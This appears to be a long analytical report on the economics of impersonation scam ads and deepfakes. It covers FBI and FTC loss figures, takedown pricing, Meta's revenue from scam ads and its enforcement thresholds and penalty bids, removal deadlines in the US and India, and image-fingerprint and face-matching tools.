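There seems to be no public estimate of the share of scam ads made with AI. The closest official figures are the FBI's, which count complaints instead of ads. In 2025, 22,364 of about a million complaints (2.2%) mentioned AI. The people who filed them lost $893 million, or 4.3% of all reported losses. For government impersonation, a category much closer to this report's subject, the AI share was under 1% of both complaints and losses.

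These shares are probably too low, since a victim who recognised a deepfake would usually not have paid. The FBI makes the same point about investment scams, where complaints that mention AI account for $632 million of more than $8 billion in losses. But a mention of AI could also refer to a chatbot, or conceivably to a bogus AI trading scheme, rather than a fake face or voice. The FBI did not record AI as a category in earlier years, so its data do not show a trend.

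The average complaint that mentioned AI involved a loss of about $40,000, nearly twice the average for all complaints. Investment fraud, which causes large losses with or without AI, makes up most of the AI-related losses, so this gap doesn't show that AI makes scams twice as lucrative. Within investment fraud, the average loss was about $145,000 in complaints that mentioned AI, 22% more than the overall average of $118,500. Differences between the victims may explain some of that gap.

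Official totals for impersonation fraud are much larger, but most of it needs no deepfake. People reported losing $3.5 billion to imposter scams in 2025, nearly three times as much as in 2020 (FTC, 2026). Business impersonators took nearly $1 billion of that, and government impersonators took about $920 million, up 17% from 2024. The FBI counted $797.9 million in government impersonation losses, up from around $405 million in 2024 (Government Executive, 2026). The two agencies collect different complaints, and neither growth rate reliably measures how fast the fraud itself is growing.

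The totals also include scams that began with a phone call, text or email, and they leave out some of the most relevant ad scams. For example, someone who lost money through one of the fake Martin Wolf ads would probably appear under investment fraud instead.

### What removal costs

Companies can pay someone else to find and remove fakes. Somerford Associates' *GCloud 15 Price List* (2026), a reseller's offer to British public bodies, lists a service that looks for fakes of one social media account and includes unlimited takedowns. It costs $11,120 a year for an organisation with up to 500 employees. Protecting an executive from fake profiles and data leaks starts at $4,160 a year, plus $1,600 for a spouse and $800 for each child. Sapphire (2024), a British security firm, listed a single takedown at £800 and a package of 25 at £16,500, or £660 each, and required customers to buy at least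 25 a year. Individuals have cheaper options. One service on the software directory Capterra charges creators $39 a month per stage name.

These are list prices, and large customers may well pay less. Some of the fees also cover searching for fakes, which is part of k. None of them guarantees a result, because the firm can only ask the platform to act.

Under a flat fee, k depends on how many fakes there are. A Somerford Associates customer with ten fake profiles a year pays $1,112 for each, and one with a thousand pays about $11. At Sapphire, a customer with 25 fakes a year pays £660 for each, but one with ten still has to buy the package of 25, which works out to £1,650 each. Removing the 1,700 Wolf ads one at a time would have cost £1.1 million at the £660 rate. But they came from only ten accounts, so if the platform had banned an account after each successful request, a single £16,500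 package would have covered the ten requests needed.

Victims who can't afford this spend time instead. In October 2024 a hacker took over the Facebook account of a recruiter for the Royal Canadian Air Force and began promoting cryptocurrency in her name. She reported it, and dozens of her friends did so several times each. She estimates that Meta received more than 100 reports before it took the account offline, more than a month later. At five minutes per report, that would be over eight hours of unpaid work. While the account was still up, a former colleague who thought he was talking to her lost C$40,000, and at least four other military colleagues also fell for the scam.

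Her case may not have been unusual. According to documents that Reuters saw, Meta's safety staff estimated in 2023 that users were filing about 100,000 valid reports a week about fraudsters messaging them, and that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of these. At that rate, Meta accepted one in every 25 valid reports. If each report took five minutes to file, users spent about two hours for each one accepted. Meta has since said it expanded the staff who deal with scam advertising.

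A platform's own cost per complaint depends on how long a person spends reviewing it. For example, if a reviewer costs $20 an hour and takes three minutes, each decision would cost $1. Checking whether a creator agreed to a particular ad could take an hour of emails, which would cost $20, so k varies greatly with the difficulty of the case. Ignoring a complaint costs nothing, so a platform that neglects most complaints can have a very low average cost per complaint.

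### How far AI review lowers k

AI can at least reduce the number of items a person has to review. Ghosh and colleagues used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, to search the Civitai requests for deepfakes of real people. It flagged 346 of the 4,847 requests, or 7%. A human checker had to read only those, and rejected 23 of them.

If a human review costs $1 and a model review costs one cent, having people read everything would have cost about $15 per deepfake request found. Having the model screen everything first would have cut that to $1.22. But nobody systematically checked the requests the model passed over, so the number it missed is unknown. For the most explicit requests, the researchers could give the model only the text, because it refused to process the pictures.

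The saving also depends on how common the fakes are. On Civitai, about one request in 15 was for a deepfake, and the model wrongly flagged about 0.5% of the others. If only one in 1,000 had been for a deepfake, the same error rate would have produced five false alarms for each real one. At those rates, a large ad platform that removed everything its software flagged would take down five legitimate ads for every fake. If it had people check each flagged ad first, it would lose part of the saving.

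A model can also recognise Emily Schuman's face far more easily than it can find out whether she agreed to the ad. A face match may be enough for public figures who never endorse anything, but if an influencer works with dozens of brands, somebody still has to ask her or check a contract, unless she has given the platform a list of permitted uses. AI review therefore lowers k most for the simple cases, which were already the cheapest.

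Even cheap review has to compete for resources. In 2023, Meta told its safety staff to limit their use of the company's computers because it was putting so much into virtual reality and AI, according to the articles in the Pulitzer Prizes' collection. Cheaper review hurts the impersonator only if the platform uses the savings to review more ads or review them sooner.

### F and k side by side

The table lists these prices, with a question mark after each figure that rests on an assumption. The platform's $1 is the cost of the three-minute review described above. The cost of removing a false paper is based on the assumption that an editor spends eight hours, at $50 an hour, contacting the people involved and preparing a retraction. F does not include the cost of ad space.

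| Impersonation | Restart cost (F) | k for the platform or publisher | k for the victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ad | $30 or less if the account is banned, plus $0–$50 for a new fake; close to $0 if only the ad goes and the fake is reusable | $1 (?) | £660 each for 25 a year through a takedown firm, £1,650 each for ten (2024 prices) |
| One fake profile | $0.08–$1.02 for a phone code, plus $0–$10 (?) for pictures or a voice | $1 (?) | $1,112 each for ten a year, $11 each for a thousand |
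| One false paper | $2 (?) for the text, plus any publication fee (?) | $400 (?) | Several hours of letters (?) |

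## Why do platforms keep running ads they suspect are scams?

Removing a scam ad takes labour and also loses the platform revenue, because the scammer is a paying customer. A social network loses almost nothing when it deletes a fake profile, but when it deletes a scam ad, it gives up the money it would have earned each time the ad was viewed again.

### What a ban costs the platform

When a platform bans a scammer, it loses less than the scammer was paying, because another advertiser takes the space. Suppose a scammer bids $12 for a thousand views, a shoe shop bids $10 and a bank bids $9. In a simple auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the runner-up's bid, so the scammer pays $10. If the platform bans the scammer, the shop wins and pays $9. The ban therefore costs the platform $1 per thousand views.

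Scammers can also increase a platform's revenue when they lose an auction. If a carmaker had bid $14, it would have paid $12 with the scammer in the auction but only $10 without. The County of Santa Clara's *Complaint for Violations of the False Advertising Law* (2026), which began a Californian lawsuit against Meta, also argues that scam bids raise ad prices for honest businesses. Meta's auction also takes account of quality and predicted response, so a ban could cost more or less than in this example. But Meta has told investors that its efforts against illicit advertising reduce its revenue, according to the Pulitzer Prizes' collection of Reuters articles.

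There are also commercial reasons to remove scams. Rob Leathern, who used to run Meta's business integrity operations, argues that when people stop trusting ads, advertising becomes less effective for every advertiser (interview in Lazarus, 2025, *Former Meta integrity chief says new report reveals ‘disappointing’ ad fraud epidemic*). Nathaniel Gleicher of Meta also says that fighting scams makes business sense (interview in Money.pl, 2026, *Meta tłumaczy się ze scamu*).

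The Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz disagrees. He told the BBC that low-quality content had never hurt Meta's ad numbers. *Low-quality content never dented Meta's ad numbers, Horwitz tells BBC* (Rijo, 2026), which reports his comments, puts the latest growth in ad revenue at 27%. Revenue might have grown even faster without the scams, but nobody can easily measure that. The revenue lost by banning a large advertiser is much easier to see, and it shows up in the same quarter as the ban.

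### How much Meta earns from scam ads

In late 2024, Meta projected that 10.1% of that year's revenue, about $16 billion, would come from ads for scams, illegal casinos, banned medical products and other banned goods, according to internal documents that Reuters published in November 2025. In a December 2024 document, Meta staff estimated that users saw 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day, meaning ads with clear signs of fraud. These brought in about $7 billion a year, or roughly $1.28 per thousand views. The 15 billion figure is the number of views, so the number of different ads is far smaller.

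According to the documents, Meta took in $3.5 billion every six months from scam ads with a higher legal risk, such as those that falsely claim to represent a brand or public figure. That was more than it expected to pay in fines. This is the closest figure available for impersonation, which the documents don't list separately.

Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, called the 10.1% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive". He said it included many legitimate ads and that Meta later found a lower figure, which he declined to give. According to Stone, Meta made the estimate to justify spending more on enforcement, and then did spend more.

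Rima Amin, a security policy manager at Meta, told a London conference in early 2026 that "real scams" might have made up 3–4% of revenue in 2024, according to The Media Leader's *Meta admits revenue from fraud and scam ads ‘might’ have accounted for* (2026). She said the 10% figure also included suspicious ads that were not clearly fraudulent, and ads from honest businesses that scammers seemed to have copied.

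Three to four percent of Meta's 2024 revenue of $164.5 billion is about $5–7 billion, close to the $7 billion in the leaked documents for high-risk scam ads. Meta and its critics may therefore roughly agree about the clearest scams and mainly dispute the other $9 billion or so. Amin's reported explanation doesn't mention illegal gambling or banned goods, which the 10.1% also covered, so it's unclear how much of that $9 billion came from legitimate ads.

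### When Meta bans an advertiser

Meta's software estimates the probability that each advertiser is committing fraud. According to the documents, Meta bans an advertiser only if the estimate is at least 95%.

Meta needs some threshold because the software makes mistakes. Let p be the probability of fraud, H the harm from leaving a fraudster on the platform, and C the harm from banning an honest advertiser. A ban is worthwhile if pH is greater than (1 − p)C. At a threshold of 95%, these are equal when C is 19 times H. If the software's probabilities are accurate and a ban is the only option, Meta would be treating one wrongful ban as equivalent to leaving 19 fraudsters on the platform.

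A wrongful ban can ruin a small shop that depends on Facebook for its customers, so a fairly high threshold for bans is defensible. But banning any advertiser, honest or not, loses Meta revenue, while users bear most of the cost of fraud. Meta is therefore likely to choose a higher threshold than its users would.

Advertisers can also keep running ads after being caught. Meta blocked a small advertiser only after it had collected at least eight flags for financial fraud, according to a 2024 document, and some "High Value Accounts" collected more than 500. The County of Santa Clara cites a Wall Street Journal report that gives the threshold as 8 to 32 automated strikes, or 4 to 16 if Meta's employees had escalated the case.

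This lowers the restart cost, F. If an account costs $30 and a video costs $1, an impersonator spends $31 per ad when the platform bans the account at the first offence. If the ban comes at the eighth offence, eight ads cost $38, or $4.75 each. An ad that earns $50 an hour then breaks even in under six minutes instead of 37.

Other impersonations weren't against the rules. In 2024, Singapore's police gave Meta 146 examples of scams aimed at people there, including job ads from people posing as large technology companies. Meta's staff found only 23% broke its policies. In 2025, they discovered $250,000 of cryptocurrency ads from an account that claimed to belong to Canada's prime minister, and noted that existing policies would not flag the account. Stone said Meta removed those ads for other reasons.

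In 2022, Meta told staff to concentrate on scammers who posed as celebrities or major brands, because such scams could upset public figures and advertisers. But by early 2023 it had laid off everyone on the team that handled advertisers' complaints about misuse of their brands.

Stone did not address the 95% threshold or the strike counts in his replies to Reuters. He said instead that Meta had by then removed more than 134 million pieces of scam ad content in 2025, and that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months. The company later raised the count for 2025 to over 159 million ads, the Miami Herald reported. Neither count shows how many scam ads stayed up. The fall in reports is better evidence, but some users may have given up reporting. Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem* questions how much the fall means when Meta was failing to act on so many valid reports. In 2023,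 Meta's goal was only to lower the share of valid scam reports it dismissed from 96% to no more than 75%.

### How much revenue could enforcement cost?

In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers was not allowed to cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, according to a document from that February. That came to about $135 million, including revenue lost from harmless ads the team blocked by mistake. Stone said the figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

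Uren (2025), in *Reuters Blows Lid on Meta's Fraud Profit Scandal*, remarked that a company willing to give up $135 million to tackle a $16 billion problem still has a $16 billion problem. The $135 million is lost revenue over six months, while the $16 billion is a full year of revenue from prohibited ads. The comparison also assumes that Meta loses everything a banned advertiser would have paid. If Meta lost only a tenth, as in the shoe shop example, it could remove $1.35 billion of prohibited ads by giving up $135 million. That is still a small share, about 15%, of what such ads would bring in over six months at the 10.1% rate.

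Meta planned to cut the share of its revenue that came from prohibited ads from 10.1% in 2024 to 7.3% by the end of 2025, 6% by the end of 2026 and 5.8% in 2027. Cutting almost three percentage points in a year would be hard under a strict limit of 0.15%, unless other advertisers replaced nearly all of the lost revenue. This gives some support to Stone's account.

The County of Santa Clara objects that Meta could meet such targets, which are set as shares of revenue, without removing any scams, just by earning more from everything else. That was not quite true for 2025. Meta's revenue rose by 22% to about $201 billion, so its 7.3% target allowed $14.7 billion from prohibited ads, less than the $16.6 billion that 10.1% represents for 2024. But if revenue keeps growing at 22% a year, it will reach about $299 billion in 2027, and Meta could meet its final target of 5.8% while earning $17.3 billion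 from prohibited ads, more than in 2024.

### The crackdown on Chinese advertisers

Facebook and Instagram are blocked in China, but Chinese companies can use them to advertise abroad. In 2024 Meta earned $18.4 billion from these companies, more than a tenth of its revenue. It calculated that about 19% of this money came from ads for scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content. Meta set up an anti-fraud team, which cut the share to 9% during the second half of 2024. Late that year Meta asked the team to pause its work, and then disbanded it. By the middle of 2025 the share had risen to about 16%.

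Stone told Reuters that the team was always meant to be temporary. He said Mark Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts against scams worldwide, including in China, and had not ordered the team's closure. He added that Meta had blocked or removed 46 million ads from its Chinese partners in 18 months, usually before anyone saw them.

The fall is good evidence that Meta could halve prohibited advertising from its worst market within months. It is less clear how much of the later rise came from disbanding the team, because around the same time Meta also shelved measures that had worked in internal tests and readmitted some 4,000 smaller Chinese ad agencies, according to Lazarus. These agencies brought in $240 million a year, about half of it from ads that broke the rules. That half is only 0.7% of Meta's Chinese revenue, so at that volume the agencies would account for less than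 one percentage point of the seven-point rise.

The share could also have risen because legitimate advertisers spent less. The retailers Shein and Temu, which were not the source of the fraud, together spent about $17 million a day in mid-2024, or roughly a third of Chinese revenue. Even if both had stopped advertising completely, the prohibited share would have risen only from 9% to about 14%, so prohibited ads probably did increase. The percentages cover all banned content, though, and nobody has published separate figures for impersonation. The percentages also don't show whether scammers moved to accounts in other countries during the crackdown.

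Part of the problem was the way Meta sold ads in China. It worked through 11 large agencies, which earned a commission of about 10% and rented accounts to smaller ones. When Meta's software flagged an ad from an ordinary advertiser, Meta often took it down immediately, but a flagged ad from one of the large agencies stayed up until a person reviewed it, which could take days or never happen. Meta staff wrote that the delay gave scammers enough time to "accomplish their objectives", which means that T was longer than T* in the break-even model.

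In May 2025, Meta's staff examined 800 accounts that had bought $28 million of prohibited ads in a month. More than three quarters of the spending came from accounts with this protection. One employee asked whether Meta would punish the agencies responsible, and another answered no, because "the revenue impact is too high". The enforcement team proposed closing only the worst accounts, which had bought $2.8 million of the ads. It expected even that revenue to return, because the advertisers could switch to other accounts. Stone said that these numbers weren't final and that Meta had removed many dozens of accounts.

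This exchange is stronger evidence about motive than the rise from 9% to 16%, because an honest decision to move staff to worse problems elsewhere could also have caused the rise. Stone gave that as the reason for dropping the goal of bringing Chinese ads up to the standard of the rest of the world.

### Penalty bids

In 2024, Meta began charging suspected scammers more to win ad auctions. This surcharge, which Meta calls a penalty bid, applies to advertisers that its software rates as likely to be fraudulent, but with less than 95% certainty.

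A penalty bid reduces the scammer's hourly margin, m. Suppose a scam takes $80 an hour from its victims and spends $30 an hour on ads, so m is $50. If the penalty raises the ad price by half, m falls to $35, and the break-even lifetime rises from 37 to 53 minutes (with F at $31). A scam that takes only $40 an hour goes from a margin of $10 to a loss of $5, so it can't break even however long it runs. Penalty bids therefore drive out the least profitable scams first, leaving those that take the most from victims for each dollar of advertising.

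This assumes both scammers keep buying the same amount of space. In practice they would also lose some auctions, so fewer people would see their ads.

The effect on the platform depends on the size of the penalty. In the earlier auction, the scammer values the space at $12 and the shoe shop bids $10:

| Measure | Who wins | What the platform earns |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Scammer | $10 |
| $1 penalty | Scammer | $11 |
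| $3 penalty | Shoe shop | $9 |
| Ban | Shoe shop | $9 |

A platform that only wanted money would set the penalty just below $2 and leave the scam running, while one that wanted to remove the scam would set it above $2. Meta can't set the penalty that precisely, because the gap between the top bids varies between auctions. With a single penalty, Meta removes some scam ads and makes money from the rest.

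Stone said the purpose of the penalties was to make suspicious advertisers less competitive, and that in Meta's tests scam reports fell and total ad revenue fell slightly. If so, the penalties were not simply a way to increase revenue, but they may still have brought in more than bans would have. In the table, the $1 penalty brings in $2 more than a ban.

Uren calls penalty bids "a two-sided incentive" because they also reward Meta for accepting risky ads. The County of Santa Clara argues that Meta should have rejected these ads because it had already identified them as likely scams. Rhode Island, the first US state to sue Meta over scam ads, also objects to the higher prices, as Stanciuc reported in *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads* (2026). No court has ruled on these claims.

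The best argument for penalty bids is that Meta is unsure whether some advertisers are frauds. If the probability of fraud is 50%, a ban would hit an honest business half the time, and a higher price would do that business less harm. The argument is weak for Beijing Tengze Technology, one of Meta's 200 largest advertisers. Meta found that more than half of the company's ads broke its rules on deceptive practices, and responded by charging it more. Meta says it later cut ties with the company, whose registered address turned out not to exist.

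According to Uren, Leathern has suggested making platforms give up whatever they earn from scam ads. In the example, the platform would then get nothing from the scammer and would prefer the shop's $9. But somebody has to establish which ads were scams, and a platform that would lose money for each one it finds has a reason not to look for them.

### What would a better penalty look like?

*Audited Auctions* (Parker, Maayan and colleagues, 2026) works out how large such a penalty should be. In its model, each bidder wants one of k identical ad spaces. Showing an ad is worth v to the bidder and e to everyone else, and e is negative if the ad is harmful. The k highest bidders win and each pays the highest losing bid, so it's best for every bidder to bid exactly v. But the auction ignores e, so a scam worth $12 to the scammer beats a shoe ad worth $10 to the shop, even if the scam costs its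 viewers $20.

The auctioneer therefore audits winners after the auction, learns e and charges a penalty R(e). Winning is now worth v − R(e), so that is what each bidder offers. If the penalty equals the harm, R(e) = −e, the bid becomes

v − (−e) = v + e

This is the ad's total value to the advertiser and everyone else combined. The highest bidders are then those whose ads have the highest total value, and Parker and colleagues prove that no other choice of winners gives a better total. In the example, the scammer's offer would be $12 − $20 = −$8, so the scammer stays out.

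In Meta's case, this rule suggests penalties much larger than the most profitable ones. If an advertiser has a 50% chance of being the scammer who causes $20 of harm, the expected harm is $10. A $10 penalty would cut the bid from $12 to $2, whereas the most profitable penalty was just under $2.

However, the model omits the conflict of interest. Its auctioneer seeks the best outcome for society rather than revenue, so it makes no difference who keeps the penalties. Parker and colleagues leave the platform's own reactions to future research. Their result also assumes perfect audits, and they warn that inaccurate ones can backfire.

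In the paper's example, a harmful advertiser values an ad space at 2 and a beneficial one values it at 1. The auctioneer audits a tenth of winners, and an audit leads to a penalty for 50% of harmful advertisers and 40% of beneficial ones. The harmful advertiser gives up only if the penalty exceeds 2/(0.1 × 0.5) = 40, while the beneficial one gives up at 1/(0.1 × 0.4) = 25. Any penalty large enough to deter the harmful advertiser therefore also deters the beneficial one. Penalty bids could have the same effect if scammers can afford to pay more than small honest businesses and Meta's software can't tell the two apart well enough.

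A penalty of 40 is also 20 times what the space is worth to the harmful advertiser, and a scammer with a false identity could disappear without paying it. Meta's penalty bids avoid this problem because the advertiser pays the higher price for the space itself.

Parker and colleagues estimated the benefits by simulating auctions with data on 11,853 posts from X. They used engagement as a stand-in for the advertiser's value and users' fact-checking notes as a measure of harm. They put the gain at very roughly $1–10 million a month for political ads on one large platform. Many of the posts were probably not ads, and the notes mostly capture misinformation, so the estimate is weak evidence about scams.

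### Do other platforms behave differently?

Google also earns money from the scam ads it shows, so Meta isn't the only platform with this incentive. Yet Meta's staff concluded in April 2025, after reviewing online communities where fraudsters discuss their trade, that it was easier to advertise scams on Meta's platforms than on Google. Propellerfish, a consultancy that advised Meta on Chinese advertisers, found that TikTok was stricter than Meta and that Google required thorough identity checks. Neither the staff nor the consultants had an obvious reason to flatter Meta's competitors, which makes their judgments more credible, but these judgments don't measure how many scams each platform shows.

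Google removed 415 million scam ads in 2024 and suspended 700,000 advertisers for impersonating public figures, according to Platformer. Platformer compares the ad removals with Meta's 134 million and takes the gap as a sign that Meta was doing worse. But Google may have removed more ads because scammers submitted more of them, and the companies may count removals differently.

Meta's platforms also account for a large share of reported scam cases. A British regulator found that they played a part in 54% of payment scam losses in 2023, more than twice the share of all other social platforms combined. In Singapore, police reported in early 2024 that over 90% of social media fraud victims had encountered the scam on Facebook or Instagram. Meta's audience is so large that it would account for many victims even if its ads were no worse than other platforms'. Some of its share may also come from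 scammers who find victims elsewhere and then talk to them on WhatsApp. Uren raises this possibility about Meta's estimate that its platforms were involved in a third of successful US scams. A fair comparison would require the percentage of each platform's ads that are scams, which no platform publishes.

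## What have removal deadlines and automated matching achieved?

A platform that earns money from scam ads has little reason to remove them quickly, so some governments now set deadlines. A deadline shortens T, the time a fake stays online. Automated matching software compares new uploads with images, faces or voices on file. This lowers k, the cost of removing each fake, and can block some fakes before anyone sees them.

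Faster removal helps people even if impersonators keep operating. The phishing sites that Moore and Clayton tracked gained victims with every extra day online, and in Truong and colleagues' simulation, removing posts within hours prevented much more exposure than removing them within a day. Speed matters most for fake nudes, because every additional viewer worsens the harm and there is often no income to cut off. Experts told the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, that victims of fake nudes benefit most from rapid removal and from ways of flagging the images that don't depend on the victim (*Non-Public Figures Need More Protection Over Sexualized Deepfakes*).

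### The Take It Down Act

The US Take It Down Act of 2025 gives platforms 48 hours after a valid request to remove an intimate image published without the consent of the person in it. The Act covers both real and AI-made images. The duties on platforms took effect on 19 May 2026 and apply to social networks, messaging apps, gaming services and many other sites, as Digital Watch's *FTC guidance sets out platform duties under Take It Down Act* explains. Each violation can cost a platform $53,088.

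According to the National Law Review, a victim has to identify the image, give contact details and briefly state in good faith that the image is nonconsensual. The platform must also make reasonable efforts to find and remove any known copies.

The FTC enforces these duties. It began in May 2026 with letters from its chairman reminding 15 large companies, including Meta, TikTok and X, to comply (FOX 11 Los Angeles, *FTC chairman urges companies to adhere with Take It Down Act*, 2026). When the duties took effect, the FTC opened a website for complaints about platforms that ignore requests (FTC, 2026). It then warned 12 companies that offer "nudify" tools, which turn a photo of a clothed person into a fake nude (JURIST, *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 'nudify' websites*, 2026). In September, the FTC asked victims to report any platform that had not acted after 48 hours (FTC, *How to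 report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images*, 2026).

None of these steps is a fine or a lawsuit, and there seems to be no public count of how many requests platforms have received or handled in time. The FTC does expect platforms to be able to demonstrate compliance, and suggests numbering every request so that victims can track it (FTC (2026)). Platforms that do this will have the data to show how often they meet the deadline.

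The Act would not have helped Emily Schuman or Martin Wolf, because the ads that impersonated them did not contain intimate images. If a similar 48-hour limit applied to scam ads, the ad from the earlier example, which earns $50 an hour and costs $31 to replace, would still make a profit of $2,369 before it came down.

The deadline also starts only when somebody sends a request, and most of the delay seems to come before that. If illegal content stays on Facebook for 31 days on average, as Truong and colleagues estimated, responding to a notice in two hours instead of a day would shorten that average by only 3%. But a deadline could make a large difference in cases like the Canadian air force recruiter's, where friends began reporting her hijacked account more than a month before Meta took it offline.

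### India's shorter deadlines

In February 2026, India cut the time platforms have to obey a removal order from a court or the government from 36 hours to three. It also cut the deadline from 24 hours to two when a person complains about an intimate image or an impersonation of themselves, including a doctored picture. Because the two-hour rule covers impersonations as well as intimate images, it applies to far more of the fakes in a takedown race than the American Act does.

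Two hours is still longer than the 37 minutes the $31 ad takes to break even. If somebody complained the moment it appeared and the platform used the full two hours, the ad would earn $100, for a profit of $69. The deadline would work much better alongside a filter that blocked 90% of attempts, with the impersonator losing an account each time. Getting one ad shown would then cost $310, so two hours online would mean a loss of $210. But if nobody complained for the first ten hours, the ad would run for twelve hours and earn $600, for a profit of $290.

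As with the American Act, there seem to be no public figures on compliance. Meta says it banned more than 12.1 million pieces of scam ad content in India in 2025, over 93% of them proactively. That was before the new deadlines, and the figure doesn't show how long the ads had been up.

Other countries are also shortening their deadlines. Britain planned a 48-hour rule for intimate images, according to a Reuters report from February 2026 that the Oversight Board cites.

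### How software recognises a copy

An image fingerprint is a short code that a program calculates from a picture. Meta's PDQ program, released in 2019, shrinks the picture to a 64-by-64 grid of grey squares and measures how the brightness varies across it, from broad patches down to finer detail. It then reduces these measurements to 256 bits, each of which is 1 if its measurement is above the median and 0 otherwise.

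The software compares two pictures by counting the bits that differ. Unrelated pictures differ in about 128 of the 256 bits on average, because each bit has an even chance of differing. Saving a picture at lower quality or making it smaller usually changes only a few bits, so platforms can treat a difference of up to about 31 as a match. Heavy cropping or mirroring can change many more bits and prevent a match. Once a person has judged the first copy, the software can block later ones at upload at almost no cost.

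The Take It Down Act relies on this kind of matching, because platforms must remove "known identical copies" of a reported image, as the FTC put it in its warning letters. It is unclear whether a slightly cropped copy counts as identical. Fingerprints are most useful for real intimate photos, because people who repost a photo usually can't make another one like it.

Fingerprint matching doesn't work on a newly generated fake. If an impersonator runs an image generator again with the same instructions, it produces a picture with a different pose, background and lighting, so its fingerprint doesn't match that of the earlier picture.

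Fingerprint matching adds less to an impersonator's costs than it did before AI. Without matching, an impersonator can post the same video from each new account, so the restart cost, F, is only the $30 price of the account. With matching, they also need a new video, which raised F to $230 when an editor charged $200 for one but raises it only to $31 now that AI can make one for $1.

Still, many impersonators reuse their material, as the buyers of the 1,700 Wolf ads did. A platform that blocked every copy of their few videos and images after the first report could have stopped many of the ads without finding each one, at least until the buyers varied them.

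### Matching faces and voices

Face matching looks for a person instead of a particular picture. A neural network (software that learns from examples) turns each face into a list of several hundred numbers. It learns to produce similar lists for photos of the same person and different lists for photos of different people. Even a new deepfake of Wolf should therefore produce a list close to the one from his profile picture. Voice matching does the same with recordings.

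The software can recognise only people whose faces or voices it has on file, and adding more people increases the number of mistakes. Suppose it wrongly matches two different people once in a million comparisons. If it compares an unknown face with 50,000 people, the chance of at least one wrong match is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^50,000 ≈ 5%

With a million people on file, it would be 63%. This may be one reason Meta's system checks only ads that already look suspicious, and only against public figures.

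Meta began testing the system in 2024 with about 50,000 public figures. In the EU and Britain, public figures have to opt in, as Wolf did. Someone like Divya Perumal, the eye surgeon in the fake glaucoma ad, may be well known to her patients but not famous enough for Meta to invite. If matching protects celebrities well, impersonators may turn to local doctors and other people the system doesn't cover. Matching also can't detect invented nurses and pharmacists, because there is no real person whose face could be enrolled.

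In tests, face matching more than doubled the number of fraudulent ads that Meta detected and removed, PPC Land reported, citing a company announcement. If the number of fakes stayed the same, Meta's older systems must have been missing more than half of them. But the announcement didn't give the earlier detection rate. If Meta went from blocking 40% of attempts to 80%, the break-even lifetime of the $31 ad would rise from about one hour to three, assuming that each blocked attempt costs the impersonator a new account. If Meta went from 5% to 10%, it would rise by only two minutes.

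YouTube's likeness detection began in October 2025 with creators in its partner programme, which shares advertising income with them. A creator enrols with a government ID and a short selfie video. The software searches new uploads for the creator's face, and the creator decides whether to request removal. At launch, the software matched only faces, so it would miss a cloned voice played over other footage.

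YouTube warned creators that the results might include genuine clips of them, because a face match doesn't show whether a video is fake. It also doesn't show whether the person agreed to the video. Letting the creator decide solves this problem but leaves the creator with much of the work. Little data has been published on how many fakes the tool has found or missed.

### What removal totals measure

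Meta says it removed 159 million scam ads in 2025, but we can't judge that number without knowing how many there were. It would be about 80% of the total if advertisers submitted 200 million scam ads, and about 16% if they submitted a billion.

The total also rises when scammers submit more ads. If a platform made impersonation so expensive that nobody tried it, its total would be zero. Deleting one account's 170 ads adds 170 to the total, so the total is a poor measure of how many scammers Meta stopped.

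Meta adds that it took down 92% of the ads before anyone reported them. People may still have seen them, since most people who see a scam ad don't report it. The percentage can also rise when a platform does a worse job. The other 8%, about 13 million ads, came down after at least one report. If Meta had ignored those reports and left the ads up, it could have said that 100% of the ads it removed came down before anyone reported them.

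The fall in user reports is a better measure because it doesn't depend on how much the platform removes. But reports may also have fallen because frustrated users stopped reporting or because deepfakes became harder to recognise. Meta's auction also favours ads that a user is likely to respond to, so sceptical people, who are the most likely to report a scam, may see fewer scam ads.

Reports can also fall while the problem grows in part of the business, as it probably did among Meta's Chinese advertisers in the first half of 2025. But those advertisers are too small a part of Meta's business to prove that the overall fall isn't real.

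A random sample of ad views would answer most of this question. If an independent auditor checked 10,000 random views and found that 100 were of scam ads, the estimated share of views going to scam ads would be 1%, with a margin of error of about 0.2 percentage points. Even at $20 per view, careful checks would cost $200,000 in total, a tiny fraction of Meta's estimated income from scam ads. Meta has published this kind of estimate for hate speech.

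### The Japanese Ad Library

In 2024, Japanese regulators were upset about investment scams and fake celebrity endorsements on Facebook and Instagram, and Meta feared that Japan would make it verify every advertiser. The regulators were searching Meta's public Ad Library as a simple test of how well the company was handling scams. Interaksyon's *Meta created ‘playbook’ to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* (2026) describes Meta's response, based on internal documents that Reuters obtained.

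Meta's staff worked out which keywords and celebrity names people in Japan used to find scam ads in the library. They then ran those searches repeatedly and deleted ads that looked fraudulent from the library, Facebook and Instagram. The aim, according to the documents, was to make such ads "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". After a few months, the staff found fewer than 100 ads in a week, and none in the last four days. A prominent Japanese legislator told a local news outlet that fraudulent ads were already decreasing. Japan did not impose the verification rules that Meta had feared.

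Andy Stone, Meta's spokesman, replied that removing scam ads from the library is not misleading, because Meta removes them from its platforms at the same time. He said staff regularly check the library because fewer scam ads there mean fewer on the platform. Sandeep Abraham, a former Meta fraud investigator, called the practice "regulatory theater".

Stone is right that the deleted ads could no longer harm anyone. If the regulators' keywords also found the most harmful ads, this may have been a sensible place to start. But the library stopped being a fair test once Meta searched for the same names as the regulators and deleted the results, because the regulators might then find no scams even if thousands remained under other names. They could have got a better picture by choosing ads at random, or by using keywords that Meta couldn't predict.

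Meta went on to compile lists of likely search terms for other countries. It also changed the library to show only active ads by default, which hid ads it had already removed, and began rechecking ads whenever they appeared in a new search. Rechecking gives Meta a second chance to catch a scam, but many ads outside the search results don't get this extra check. A journalist who finds few scams in the library may therefore underestimate how many scams users see.

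### Wrongful removals and false notices

A two-hour deadline leaves little time to find out whether a complaint is true. Someone who appears in a genuine but embarrassing video can claim it is a deepfake, and a business can report a competitor's ads as impersonations. Sending a false notice takes almost no effort, especially if AI writes it. The platform may find it easier to remove the video than to investigate, particularly if it risks a penalty only for leaving the video up.

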